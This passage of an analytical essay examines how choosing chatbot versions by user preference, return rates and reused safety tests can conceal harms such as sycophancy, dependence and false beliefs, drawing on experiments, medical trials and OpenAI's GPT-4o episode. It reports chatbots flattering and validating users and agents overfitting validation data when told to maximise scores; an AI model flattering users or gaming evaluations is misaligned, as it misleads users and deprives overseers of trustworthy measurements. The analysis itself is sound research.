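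Kohavi and colleagues explain the result by splitting the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of activity that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. Suppose a user has ten sessions a month with two queries in each, for a total of 20 queries. If bad search results raise the average to 2.3 queries per session, the total immediately rises to 23. If the user later gets frustrated and has only eight sessions a month, the total falls to 18.4, but a short test will have ended by then. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend trying to increase sessions per user, because satisfied people come back more often. They prefer queries per session to fall, as long as people still find what they need.

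A chatbot's return rate is similar to sessions per user, so companies that use it avoid Bing's mistake of counting messages. But people may come back because the last visit helped them or because they find it hard to stop.

If a chatbot becomes less validating and its return rate falls, the people using it less might have lost something valuable, or they might be escaping a dependence. OpenAI faced this ambiguity after it released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the new model was less validating and safer for people in distress, but some users found it colder and felt that they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

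An experiment could separate these explanations by taking access away from a random half of a group of willing heavy users for a month. Researchers would then compare how sleep, work and friendships changed for those users and for the ones who kept access. Asking users whether they missed the chatbot wouldn't help, because both dependent and satisfied users probably would.

### Effects that change over time

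The effect of a new version can change as people get used to it. A novelty effect is a temporary reaction to something new. When Microsoft made the Hotmail link on its home page open in a new tab, clicks jumped, probably because surprised users clicked it several times. With a primacy effect, by contrast, experienced users do worse at first because they are used to the old version.

Most apparent trends in the first few days are neither novelty nor primacy effects. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that if a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that will contain 95% of results after three weeks. When such a result drifts back towards zero, it can easily look as if users are changing their minds. The researchers couldn't find any experiment of their own in which novelty or primacy reversed a significant effect. This is reassuring about changes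 over a few weeks, but it is weaker evidence about habits and skills that take months to form or fade.

Running a test longer gives effects time to appear but doesn't always make the estimate more precise. For sessions per user, the confidence interval for the percentage change hardly narrowed over 31 days, because differences between users grew almost as fast as the extra data could average them out. To measure such a metric more precisely, a company needs more users each day.

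Google has run careful experiments on slow changes in behaviour. Showing more advertisements on a search page raises revenue immediately, but people who see many poor ones learn to ignore them all. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain how their team measured this "ads blindness". They couldn't just compare users who saw more advertisements with users who saw fewer over several months. The immediate effect of the extra advertisements also varied with the season and with other updates, and that variation could be larger than the slow effect they were looking for.

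To solve this, the researchers gave one group the new system and another the old one for about three months, then gave both groups the same system. Any remaining difference had to come from what people had learned. In a second design, they compared people who had used the new system for weeks with a fresh group who got it for only one day. Both groups saw the same thing on that day, so the researchers could track the learning as it happened.

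Across ten changes to the advertising system, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. A similar curve for a chatbot's return rate would be

effect on day t = immediate effect + final learned effect × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where τ sets how slowly people learn. Suppose a new chatbot version raises return by 0.5 percentage points at once but eventually drives it down by 2 points, with τ equal to 60 days. A seven-day test would show an average gain of 0.39 points. The effect would turn negative after about 17 days, and after 90 days it would be a loss of about 1 point.

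Hohnhold and colleagues found strong learned effects on smartphones. Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search by about half over two years, which the researchers say was good for both users and the business. In this case the company's long-term interest matched its users', and only the short tests were misleading.

A chatbot company could use Google's first design to look for lost skills. It would give two groups different versions of its chatbot for three months, then ask both to write, plan or solve problems without any chatbot. A difference in the quality of their work would be a lasting effect of the versions that return rates would not show.

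Sharma and colleagues describe conversations in which this kind of loss seems plausible. Some users asked Claude for romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges. Claude gave them exact wording, emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait, and they came back for the next message without learning to write their own. But nobody tested these users' skills before and after, so the transcripts only illustrate how a loss could happen. Losing a skill isn't always a harm, and Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They are more concerned about the skills people need to see the world accurately, judge it for themselves and act on their own values.

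### Harms that users can't perceive

A user who asks a question usually doesn't know the answer, so a confident mistake can earn the same rating as a correct reply. If the user goes on believing the mistake, running the test for longer will not change the rating.

People also don't seem to become much more careful when a mistake would do them more harm. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Even when the advice was hard to reverse or had serious consequences, more than 60% said they had followed it. An exploratory analysis linked flattery to a higher rate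 of following advice, but the broader measure of sycophancy showed no such link.

Most of the advice in this experiment was harmless, and the researchers filtered out any reply that their detector flagged as dangerous, so the result doesn't show that people came to harm. It does suggest that a company can't rely on users to reject bad advice when it matters most.

However, people may trust an adviser without acting on the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a real donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Yet donations did not differ between the groups. A preference metric can therefore overstate a model's influence as well as hide it.

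To find false beliefs, a company would have to measure beliefs directly. It could ask a random sample of users in each arm factual questions about the subjects they had discussed, and compare the shares who answered correctly. This works for medicine or history, but not for a claim about a user's mother, which neither the company nor the model can check.

### People outside the test

An A/B test leaves out people who don't use the chatbot, such as the colleague who gets an angry email the chatbot helped write, or the friend who never gets an apology. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery made participants less willing to repair a conflict, but the other person in the conflict took no part in the experiments. Hohnhold and colleagues describe a similar gap at Google, where tests that randomise users can't capture how a change affects advertisers and website owners, or how they respond.

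Sometimes the people harmed are in the test, but in both arms. Standard methods assume that each user's outcome depends only on the version that user received. Interference is the name for what happens when one user's version affects another user. Let d be the direct effect of a new version on its own users, h the effect on everyone else if all users have it, and s the share of users who have it during the test. If the effect on others spreads evenly and grows in proportion to s, then

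average change in the new version's arm = d + s × h

average change in the old version's arm = s × h

measured difference = d

effect after full release = d + h

For example, suppose a new version encourages people to send harsher messages during arguments. Sending them raises the senders' wellbeing by 0.5 points, but after a full release everyone would lose 0.8 points from receiving them. If only 1% of users get the new version during the test, people in both arms lose just 0.008 points, and the loss cancels out of the comparison. The test shows a gain of 0.5 points, while a full release would cause a net loss of 0.3. A larger test would measure the gain more precisely but would still miss the loss.

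A company can reduce this problem by giving everyone in a workplace, school or town the same version and comparing whole groups. Most of the harsh messages then stay within one arm. The test needs many groups, each fairly self-contained. People who don't use the chatbot will still be missing from the results unless someone surveys them.

### People who disappear from the data

User feedback can miss the worst outcomes because some of the people a company most needs to hear from can't answer a survey or press thumbs-down. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These reports don't establish what ChatGPT contributed to each case.

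The absence of harmed users can even raise an average. Suppose 0.1% of users have a wellbeing score of 20 and everyone else has 60, so the average is 59.96. If a new version puts everyone in the first group in hospital and they stop answering, the average among the remaining users rises to 60. Meta's engagement depth metric has the same weakness.

A return rate that includes everyone assigned to the test is better, because it counts missing people as not returning. If the vulnerable 0.1% had come back on 90% of days, their absence would lower the rate by 0.09 percentage points. A very large test could detect that drop, but the drop would look the same as a few bored users leaving, and a slightly higher return rate among everyone else would hide it.

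Research trials can lose people in the same way. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants until the follow-up and found no evidence that dropout differed between groups. This check is useful, but groups with equal dropout can still lose people for different reasons. To learn what happened to users who left, a company would need to contact them or, with users' consent, link its records to hospital and death records.

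### Predicting a late outcome from an early one

Companies can't wait years before every release, so they look for an early outcome, which researchers call a surrogate, to stand in for a late one. When a company chooses a model by how many users return the next day, it uses return as a surrogate for lasting value, whether or not it has checked that the two are correlated.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early outcomes into a single prediction. They tested the method on a job-training programme in California, using employment in the first six quarters to estimate the programme's effect over nine years. A blog post from the World Bank explains the steps. The researchers first take people whose late outcomes they already know and fit an equation such as

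employment after nine years = a + b₁ × employment in quarter 1 + … + b₆ × employment in quarter 6

They then put each new participant's early results into the equation and compare the average prediction in the two arms. Six quarters of data were enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment, with standard errors 35% smaller than if the researchers had waited for the real outcome.

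*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this method:

- Unconfoundedness: nothing that affects the outcomes also influenced who got the treatment. Random assignment in an A/B test ensures this.
- Surrogacy: once we know a person's early outcomes and background, knowing which treatment they got doesn't improve the prediction of the late outcome.
- Comparability: the relationship between early and late outcomes in the older data still holds in the new experiment.

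For chatbots, surrogacy is the hardest of these to believe. It fails if a new version affects people in some way that the early outcomes don't capture. In a simple linear case,

true late effect = b × effect on the early outcome + effect by other routes

The index estimates only the first part. Suppose each extra percentage point of return is associated with 0.05 points more wellbeing six months later, and a new version raises return by 2 percentage points. The index predicts a wellbeing gain of 0.1 points. If the version also lowers wellbeing by 0.4 points by giving users false beliefs or damaging their friendships, the true effect is a loss of 0.3 points.

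Surrogacy can fail even if a change affects the late outcome only through the early one. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this can happen when an unmeasured trait affects both outcomes. Suppose that people with satisfying jobs tend to use a chatbot every day and also tend to be happy six months later. Most daily users of the old version have such jobs. A new version sends reminders, which bring back many other people without changing anyone's happiness. An index that predicts later happiness from daily use then predicts that the new daily users will be as happy as the old ones, so it reports a benefit that doesn't exist.

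In the surrogate paradox, a treatment's effect on a surrogate measure predicts the wrong direction for its effect on the real outcome. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the main form as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate on average, and improving the surrogate improves the real outcome on average, but the treatment makes the real outcome worse.

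The standard example is a heart medicine trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987. Doctors hoped that suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden death. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* recounts that 755 patients received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo. Researchers stopped this part of the trial after an average of ten months because patients on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5). *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* confirms that the drugs did suppress the extra beats, as doctors expected. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early, in 1992, with more deaths among treated patients.

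The trial showed that these drugs were dangerous, but it couldn't show whether suppressing the extra beats was itself bad. *Causal discernment and the direction of clinical research* (2026) points out that the drugs may have caused harm through a separate mechanism, in which case another way of suppressing the beats might still save lives. Likewise, even if one version of a chatbot raises return and harms its users, another might raise return by giving better answers and benefit them.

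The paradox can occur even when the surrogate correlates strongly with the real outcome. Suppose every extra day of use benefits every user. A new version leads 90% of users to come back one more day a week, which raises each one's wellbeing by 1 point. The other 10% come back two fewer days a week, and each lost day lowers their wellbeing by 10 points. Average use rises by 0.7 days a week, but average wellbeing falls by 1.1 points.

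Experience with past treatments can reduce the risk. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) describes a method that uses earlier trials to work out how much a treatment must improve the surrogate before harm to the real outcome becomes unlikely. Google did something similar with its advertisements. It trained a model on past changes to the system, each followed for about three months, and not just on differences between users. This tests more directly whether changes that improve an early metric also improve a late one. But each long study provided only one data point, and the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict. A chatbot company would have to follow many past releases for months before it could build such a model.

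### What longer chatbot trials have found

A few randomised trials have followed chatbot users for days or weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the month-long trials, gives the clearest evidence that early ratings can mislead. The researchers made five versions of a Llama model by strengthening or weakening one direction in its internal activity. The versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and "relationship-seeking", with more humour, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for five-to-ten-minute conversations every weekday for four weeks.

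| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 |
| Helpfulness, average over the month | +0.2, not significant |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People grew tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more. They would have rated the warm versions about 10 points more engaging on average in the first week, so a one-week test would have exaggerated the lasting difference. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the gap would have closed about two and a half weeks after the trial ended, although nobody has tested that.

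Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month, and more steeply for the warm versions, while people's sense that the model understood them declined. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" without "liking", a pattern familiar from research on addiction. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so part of it may be an ordinary reaction to that loss. Participants were also expected to talk to the model every weekday, so the trial measured what they intended to do, not whether a warm version made them return more often.

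The warm versions did not measurably change emotional or social health. The 95% interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, which rules out a large average effect over four weeks. Talking about emotional subjects instead of politics made emotional health slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations. The warm versions also made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI is conscious, a change that did not appear in a separate group who had only one conversation. Whether or not that belief is true, a model can gradually shift beliefs on a subject that no satisfaction survey covers.

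The most appealing version was only moderately warm. Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were fairly close to the level of warmth that maximised both appeal and attachment. They suggest that developers may have reached that level by relying on short-term preferences, but the trial didn't test this.

Another four-week trial is easier to misread. Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an engaging voice, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked.

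The best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't randomise how long people used it. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but a divorce during the month, for example, might have made someone lonelier and also led them to use ChatGPT more. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, and so did time spent with other people. The trial had no group that didn't use a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

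The randomised comparisons gave smaller and more mixed results. At the same amount of daily use, people in the voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. The coefficients for loneliness were 0.03 and 0.04, on a scale from 1 to 4. People who discussed personal subjects were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything.

Even these comparisons don't give the full effect of each version, because the versions changed how long people used the chatbot. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 minutes typing. Suppose a voice directly lowers loneliness by 0.03 but adds two minutes of daily use, and each extra minute raises loneliness by 0.03. An analysis that holds time constant would show a benefit of 0.03, but people given the voice would end up 0.03 lonelier. A company deciding which version to release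 needs to know the overall effect, including the effect of added use. If it chose by time spent, it would pick the engaging voice without knowing how it affects loneliness.

The experiment by Luettgau and colleagues shows that an early measurement can also overstate harm. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than people who had talked about hobbies, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the chatbot's advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group, so the personal advice probably wasn't the reason. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, with no sign of a difference between groups. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so it can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than not using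 one.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues also studied repeated use in a shorter trial at Google DeepMind, *Tailored to you* (2026), in which 992 people discussed relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. Some models had access to earlier conversations or questionnaire answers, and others had no information about the user. How close people felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. The researchers randomised only the personalisation, so the evidence that repeated exposure caused the changes over the five days is weaker.

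These trials may understate the harm a commercial chatbot could do. In a pilot, Akbulut and colleagues noticed their model sometimes heightening the emotion in conversations, so they changed its instructions before the main study. Luettgau and colleagues blocked dangerous advice. Ethics requires such precautions, but they remove some of the behaviour a company would most want to study. The trials also recruited mostly ordinary adults for brief daily conversations, while the people in the worst reported cases talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day.

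### Why return visits are still informative

People often come back to a product because it is good, and experiments support this. Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug that gave some Bing users such a bad experience that their behaviour still hadn't fully recovered three months later. Hohnhold and colleagues found that people became more willing to click on Google's advertisements after seeing ones that were relevant and led to good pages. In both cases, users learned from experience, and their later behaviour reflected quality better than their first reaction did.

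The same should be true of many uses of a chatbot. A programmer soon finds out whether the code runs, and a tourist finds out whether the museum is open. Emotional conversations can help too. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially when the subject was negative, though the study doesn't show whether the benefit lasts.

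Return rates are a weaker signal when users can't check the advice or when they come back for the conversation itself. Waiting longer to measure them may not help. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month of use made the warm versions less appealing but strengthened people's attachment to them. A one-month return rate would therefore be a better guide than a one-day rate if appeal decides whether people return, but it could be a worse one if attachment does. A company could look for this problem by reporting return rates separately for practical and personal conversations. A version that brings people back mainly for personal conversations deserves a closer look before release, even if its overall return rate is the highest.

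## What happens when selection is repeated release after release

Companies keep updating their chatbots, so a company that chooses models by user preference makes that choice repeatedly. Willison noted that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates by May 2025. If each new set of candidates starts from the model chosen last time, a shift too small to matter in one release can become large after several.

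### How small shifts add up

In the earlier example, a company picked the best-liked of ten candidates. The harmful trait had a correlation of 0.5 with what users like, the metric had a reliability of 0.5, and that choice raised expected harm by 0.54 standard deviations. Suppose the company then makes ten new candidates by modifying the winner, and their harm varies around the winner's level as widely as before. The second choice adds another 0.54, and after five such releases expected harm is 2.7 standard deviations above the starting point. If the original version endorsed bad plans in 20% of conversations and the standard deviation among candidates is 4 percentage points, the fifth release would endorse them in about 31%.

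Each A/B test compares the new version only with the one before it, and the expected difference between them is about 2.2 points. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 5,500 test conversations per version. Detecting the total rise of 11 points takes only about 250 per version, but the company would have to compare the fifth release with the original.

Chance also hides the trend. In this example, each new release is more harmful than the last about 71% of the time, so nearly three in ten look like improvements. Over several releases, the random changes partly cancel out while the average shift keeps adding up, so the fifth release is more harmful than the original about 90% of the time.

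All of this assumes that new candidates fully inherit the last winner's harm. If they inherit only a share g of its difference from the original version, then

total shift after t releases = 0.54 × (1 + g + g² + … + g^(t−1))

| Share inherited (g) | Shift after one release | Shift after five releases | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 1.83 | 2.72 |
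| 1 | 0.54 | 2.72 | none |

A company that retrains from the same base model with the original recipe every time would be near the top of the table, and one that keeps modifying its last winner would be near the bottom. OpenAI starts post-training from a pre-trained base model, so it doesn't have to reuse the previous version's weights, but it can still reuse the winning recipe, the reward signals and users' ratings of that version. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how large g is.

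A model's behavior can change gradually over many releases. The share of responses with positive sentiment from Meta's social chatbot rose by about 15 percentage points over fifteen versions, or roughly one point per version. Meta also trained the chatbot for qualities that users like, so selection caused at most part of the rise.

Repeated selection also accumulates benefits. If users dislike invented facts, and the correlation for that harm is −0.3, five rounds of selection would reduce the harm by 1.6 standard deviations.

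The accumulation slows or stops if the correlation weakens. If users like moderate validation best, as Yu and Rau's results suggest, selection will eventually keep the model near that level, which may still be more flattery than is good for them. The shift is also smaller if later candidates differ less from one another, or if the company starts screening for the harm.

### Guardrails and biocreep

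Guardrail metrics can drift in the same way when a company compares each release with the previous one. If each of five successive releases is allowed to be 5% worse than the last, the total worsening can reach 1.05⁵ − 1, or 28%. OpenAI estimated that 560,000 weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and an increase of that size would add about 155,000 people.

A proper non-inferiority test makes the full 28% increase unlikely, because a candidate that is exactly 5% worse passes only 5% of the time. Smaller increases are much more likely to pass. A test large enough to pass an equally safe candidate 80% of the time also passes one that is 2% worse about 44% of the time. Five such releases would raise the harm by 10%.

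Medical researchers call this problem biocreep. If a second drug passes a non-inferiority trial against the first, it may become the standard in the next trial, and a third drug then only has to come close to the second. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original.

Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the margins in 174 trials. Among trials that counted successes and failures, the standard treatment succeeded in 82% of patients on average, and the median margin let the new treatment's success rate be up to 10 percentage points lower. They then simulated each trial, assuming that 69% of the new treatments were worse than the standard. In the median trial, a treatment that passed had a 56% chance of being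 worse.

That figure depends heavily on the assumed share of new treatments that were worse. When the researchers assumed that only half were worse, an average of 36% of the treatments that passed were worse. A slightly less effective drug can also be worth having if it is safer or cheaper. Because the researchers looked at each trial separately, their study shows how a decline could start but not how far any chain of drugs has declined.

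Imperfect trials make biocreep more likely. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the two groups become more alike, and the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A chatbot test would have the same weakness if many users used both versions, for instance through two accounts.

The usual remedy is a reference that stays fixed. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine trials, recommends basing margins partly on the trials that first compared the standard drug with a placebo. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids the problem for treatment lengths by testing all of them in one trial, instead of shortening the treatment a little in each new trial. For a chatbot, a 5% limit measured against a fixed version permits 5% in total, however many releases follow. A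 company that keeps the old model's weights can also run that model on safety tests invented years later. Comparing against the old model would not work for harms that depend on how people use chatbots at the time, such as growing attachment, unless some users still had the old version.

### What OpenAI went back to

When OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it restored the late-March version known as GG, which was also too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding, which an earlier version would have removed along with the flattery.

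Going back one release removes only the harm added in that release. In the five-release example, that would be 0.54 of the 2.7 standard deviations, and the next candidate would then only have to look acceptable compared with a version that still had most of the added harm.

This doesn't establish that repeated selection made GG sycophantic. OpenAI hasn't published sycophancy scores for GPT-4o's successive updates, and a training change shared by the March and April versions could explain why both were sycophantic. GPT-5 was less validating, which shows that a company can reverse such a trend with a new model.

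### Reusing the same tests

A/B tests collect new user behaviour each time, but a company often runs the same offline safety tests on successive versions. Engineers see the results, change the model and test it again. After many rounds, a model can do well on those test questions without being any safer on other questions.

Research on adaptive data analysis studies this problem, in which people decide what to test on a dataset based on earlier results from it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated it with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They gave each record random values for 10,000 variables and a random label, so no predictor could have a true accuracy above 50%. They used 10,000 records for training and kept another 10,000 aside for testing, as a holdout. They then built a predictor from 500 variables that happened to correlate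 with the label in the same direction in both sets, and it appeared to be over 63% accurate on the holdout.

The inflation comes from adding up many small correlations. Each chosen number has a correlation of only about 0.015 with the holdout labels. Summing 500 of these numbers gives a signal of about 7.6 against noise of about 22.4, which is enough to predict the holdout labels correctly 63% of the time. The correlations are due to chance, so the signal disappears on new data.

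Dwork and colleagues propose a "reusable holdout" that reveals as little as possible about its data. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. After a set number of such disagreements, it stops returning scores. In the experiment with random data, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

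*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a simpler method for competitions in which people submit many models to a public leaderboard. The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.01, the best score can improve only about 100 times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the test data. When submissions increase from 100 to 10,000, the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows tenfold, while the Ladder's guaranteed limit on the error grows by only about 26%.

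Overfitting of this kind has often been smaller than researchers feared. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested image-recognition models on new versions of two test sets that researchers had reused for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on one and 11% to 14% on the other, but the models stayed in almost exactly the same order. A gain of one percentage point on the old tests came with a gain of more than one point on the new ones, so slightly harder images explain the drop better than overfitting does. Public leaderboards on the competition site Kaggle also predicted rankings on hidden data very well, according to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025).

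Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of choosing training settings using the test data. This inflated scores, but usually by less than the ordinary variation between training runs, and it hardly changed the rankings. On two image benchmarks, between 41% and 48% of runs gained nothing, nearly always because the same settings scored best on both the test data and separate validation data. But each choice was among only 30 randomly drawn settings, so the study is weak evidence about the effect of adjusting models in response to results for years.

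*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) offers an explanation for these reassuring results. Successful machine learning strategies can usually be described briefly, which leaves little room for the quirks of a test set. The researchers had AI agents develop models on eight datasets, summarised each strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and gave the summary to new agents that had never seen the validation data. The new agents largely matched the original results. But when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise their scores by any means, 38 of 102 checkpoints scored over 10% better on that data than on fresh data. That advantage disappeared when new agents worked from the summaries.

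A company that judges its chatbot on many criteria may have less protection. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) points out that a model can set a new record under one weighting of the criteria without being best under another. Each record reveals more about the test data. In the worst case, the amount of test data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions if the number of criteria is fixed. If the number of criteria grows with that logarithm, the amount needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

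Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks, making thousands of submissions to each. With feedback on separate tasks, the attack succeeded 95% of the time in producing a model that ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones, compared with 49% with only a single overall score. They leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem.

When a chatbot company tunes its models repeatedly, an old safety test can become less informative, while new user data keeps the preference metric accurate. The company then still selects strongly for what users like as its screening for harm weakens. New safety questions would help. Better statistics for the preference metric would not, because the Ladder could correctly confirm five real gains in return rate while the harm correlated with them accumulated.

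### When users don't want the old model to go

The users a company listens to also change from one release to the next. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it planned to remove GPT-4o. Users protested, and within days Sam Altman said paying customers could keep it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it wrote that some paying users preferred the model's conversational style and warmth, and that their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company added controls for warmth and enthusiasm, so users could choose these qualities instead of receiving them by default. This is a reasonable response if those users simply like a friendly tone, but it is riskier if they had come to depend on being agreed with, because their feedback could then bring back part of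 what OpenAI was trying to remove.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day, or about 100,000 people by Quiroz-Gutierrez's estimate. The percentage understates the model's appeal if it includes free users, who could not select it. Business and education customers kept limited access until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

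Some users tried to build their own copies of GPT-4o through the API, the service that lets software developers use OpenAI's models. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that the campaign was still going eight months after the model was removed. One supporter asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights so that it could remain available without the company.

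These protests make a mistaken release harder to correct. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update within days, but removing GPT-4o from every ChatGPT plan took nearly eight months from the first attempt. A company that expects such protests has a reason to keep a model it would not choose to release today. The protests don't show that GPT-4o harmed the people who wanted to keep it, and a psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some of them may have benefited from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot.

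Users who quit also affect the results. Suppose half of a chatbot's users choose the more flattering of two candidates 60% of the time and the other half choose it 40% of the time, so the candidates tie. If the company releases the flattering one and half of the second group quits, the more flattering candidate in the next similar comparison will win 53% of the time, although nobody has changed their mind. A large A/B test would measure that lead precisely, but only among the users who stayed.

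It is unknown whether this has happened at any company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that the rate at which subscribers leave remains a challenge for OpenAI, but doesn't say whether those who leave dislike flattery. The opposite can also happen. If GPT-4o's admirers left after its retirement, the remaining users may be less fond of flattery, on average, than the user base was before.

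### Pressure to raise usage

Competition gives companies a reason to rely more on preference metrics. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" at OpenAI in October 2025 and told employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". His announcement linked to the goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Early that December, Altman followed with a "code red" memo. To improve ChatGPT, the company delayed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant, the Associated Press reported in Newsday. Platformer reported that Google's rival assistant, Gemini, had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) describe the memo as putting popularity ahead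 of more ambitious research. In a longer extract reposted by Low (2025), Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals".

That instruction is about training, so it could change the candidates as well as the choice among them. It wouldn't necessarily make them more harmful, because user signals can also help identify slow or unhelpful answers, and the memo's goals also included better speed and reliability. Still, the April 2025 update had gone wrong partly because OpenAI gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked. A fixed growth target also makes it harder to reject a popular candidate over a suspected harm, particularly one that staff have noticed but can't yet measure.

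OpenAI also had strong reasons to be careful. By November 2025 it faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and it had added safeguards for users in distress. But a company sees a fall in daily use within days, while a lawsuit may come months after the harm and concern a model that has already been replaced.

Competition can also undo one company's restraint. If a company rejects its most flattering candidate and a rival releases a similar one, users who prefer flattery can switch. Users then select among companies' models much as each company selects among its own candidates. This selection may favour safer models if the most capable ones are also the least harmful, but a company that accepts lower usage to avoid a hidden harm can't count on users to notice and reward that choice.

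## Selection rules that take harm into account

A company that suspects its preference metric of favouring a harmful trait can keep asking users and change the rule that turns test results into a release. Four rules are worth comparing:

- Top score: release the candidate users like most. This assumes that harm doesn't rise with preference, or that the metric already counts it.
- Pass mark, then preference: reject candidates that do badly on harm tests, and release the best liked of the rest. This assumes that the tests cover the important harms and that anything under the limit is acceptable.
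- Weighted index: subtract a multiple of each candidate's measured harm from its preference score, and release the highest result. This assumes that the company can say how much preference a given amount of harm should cancel.
- Expert veto: let experienced testers block a candidate whatever its scores. This assumes that they notice faults the metrics miss, and that managers obey them.

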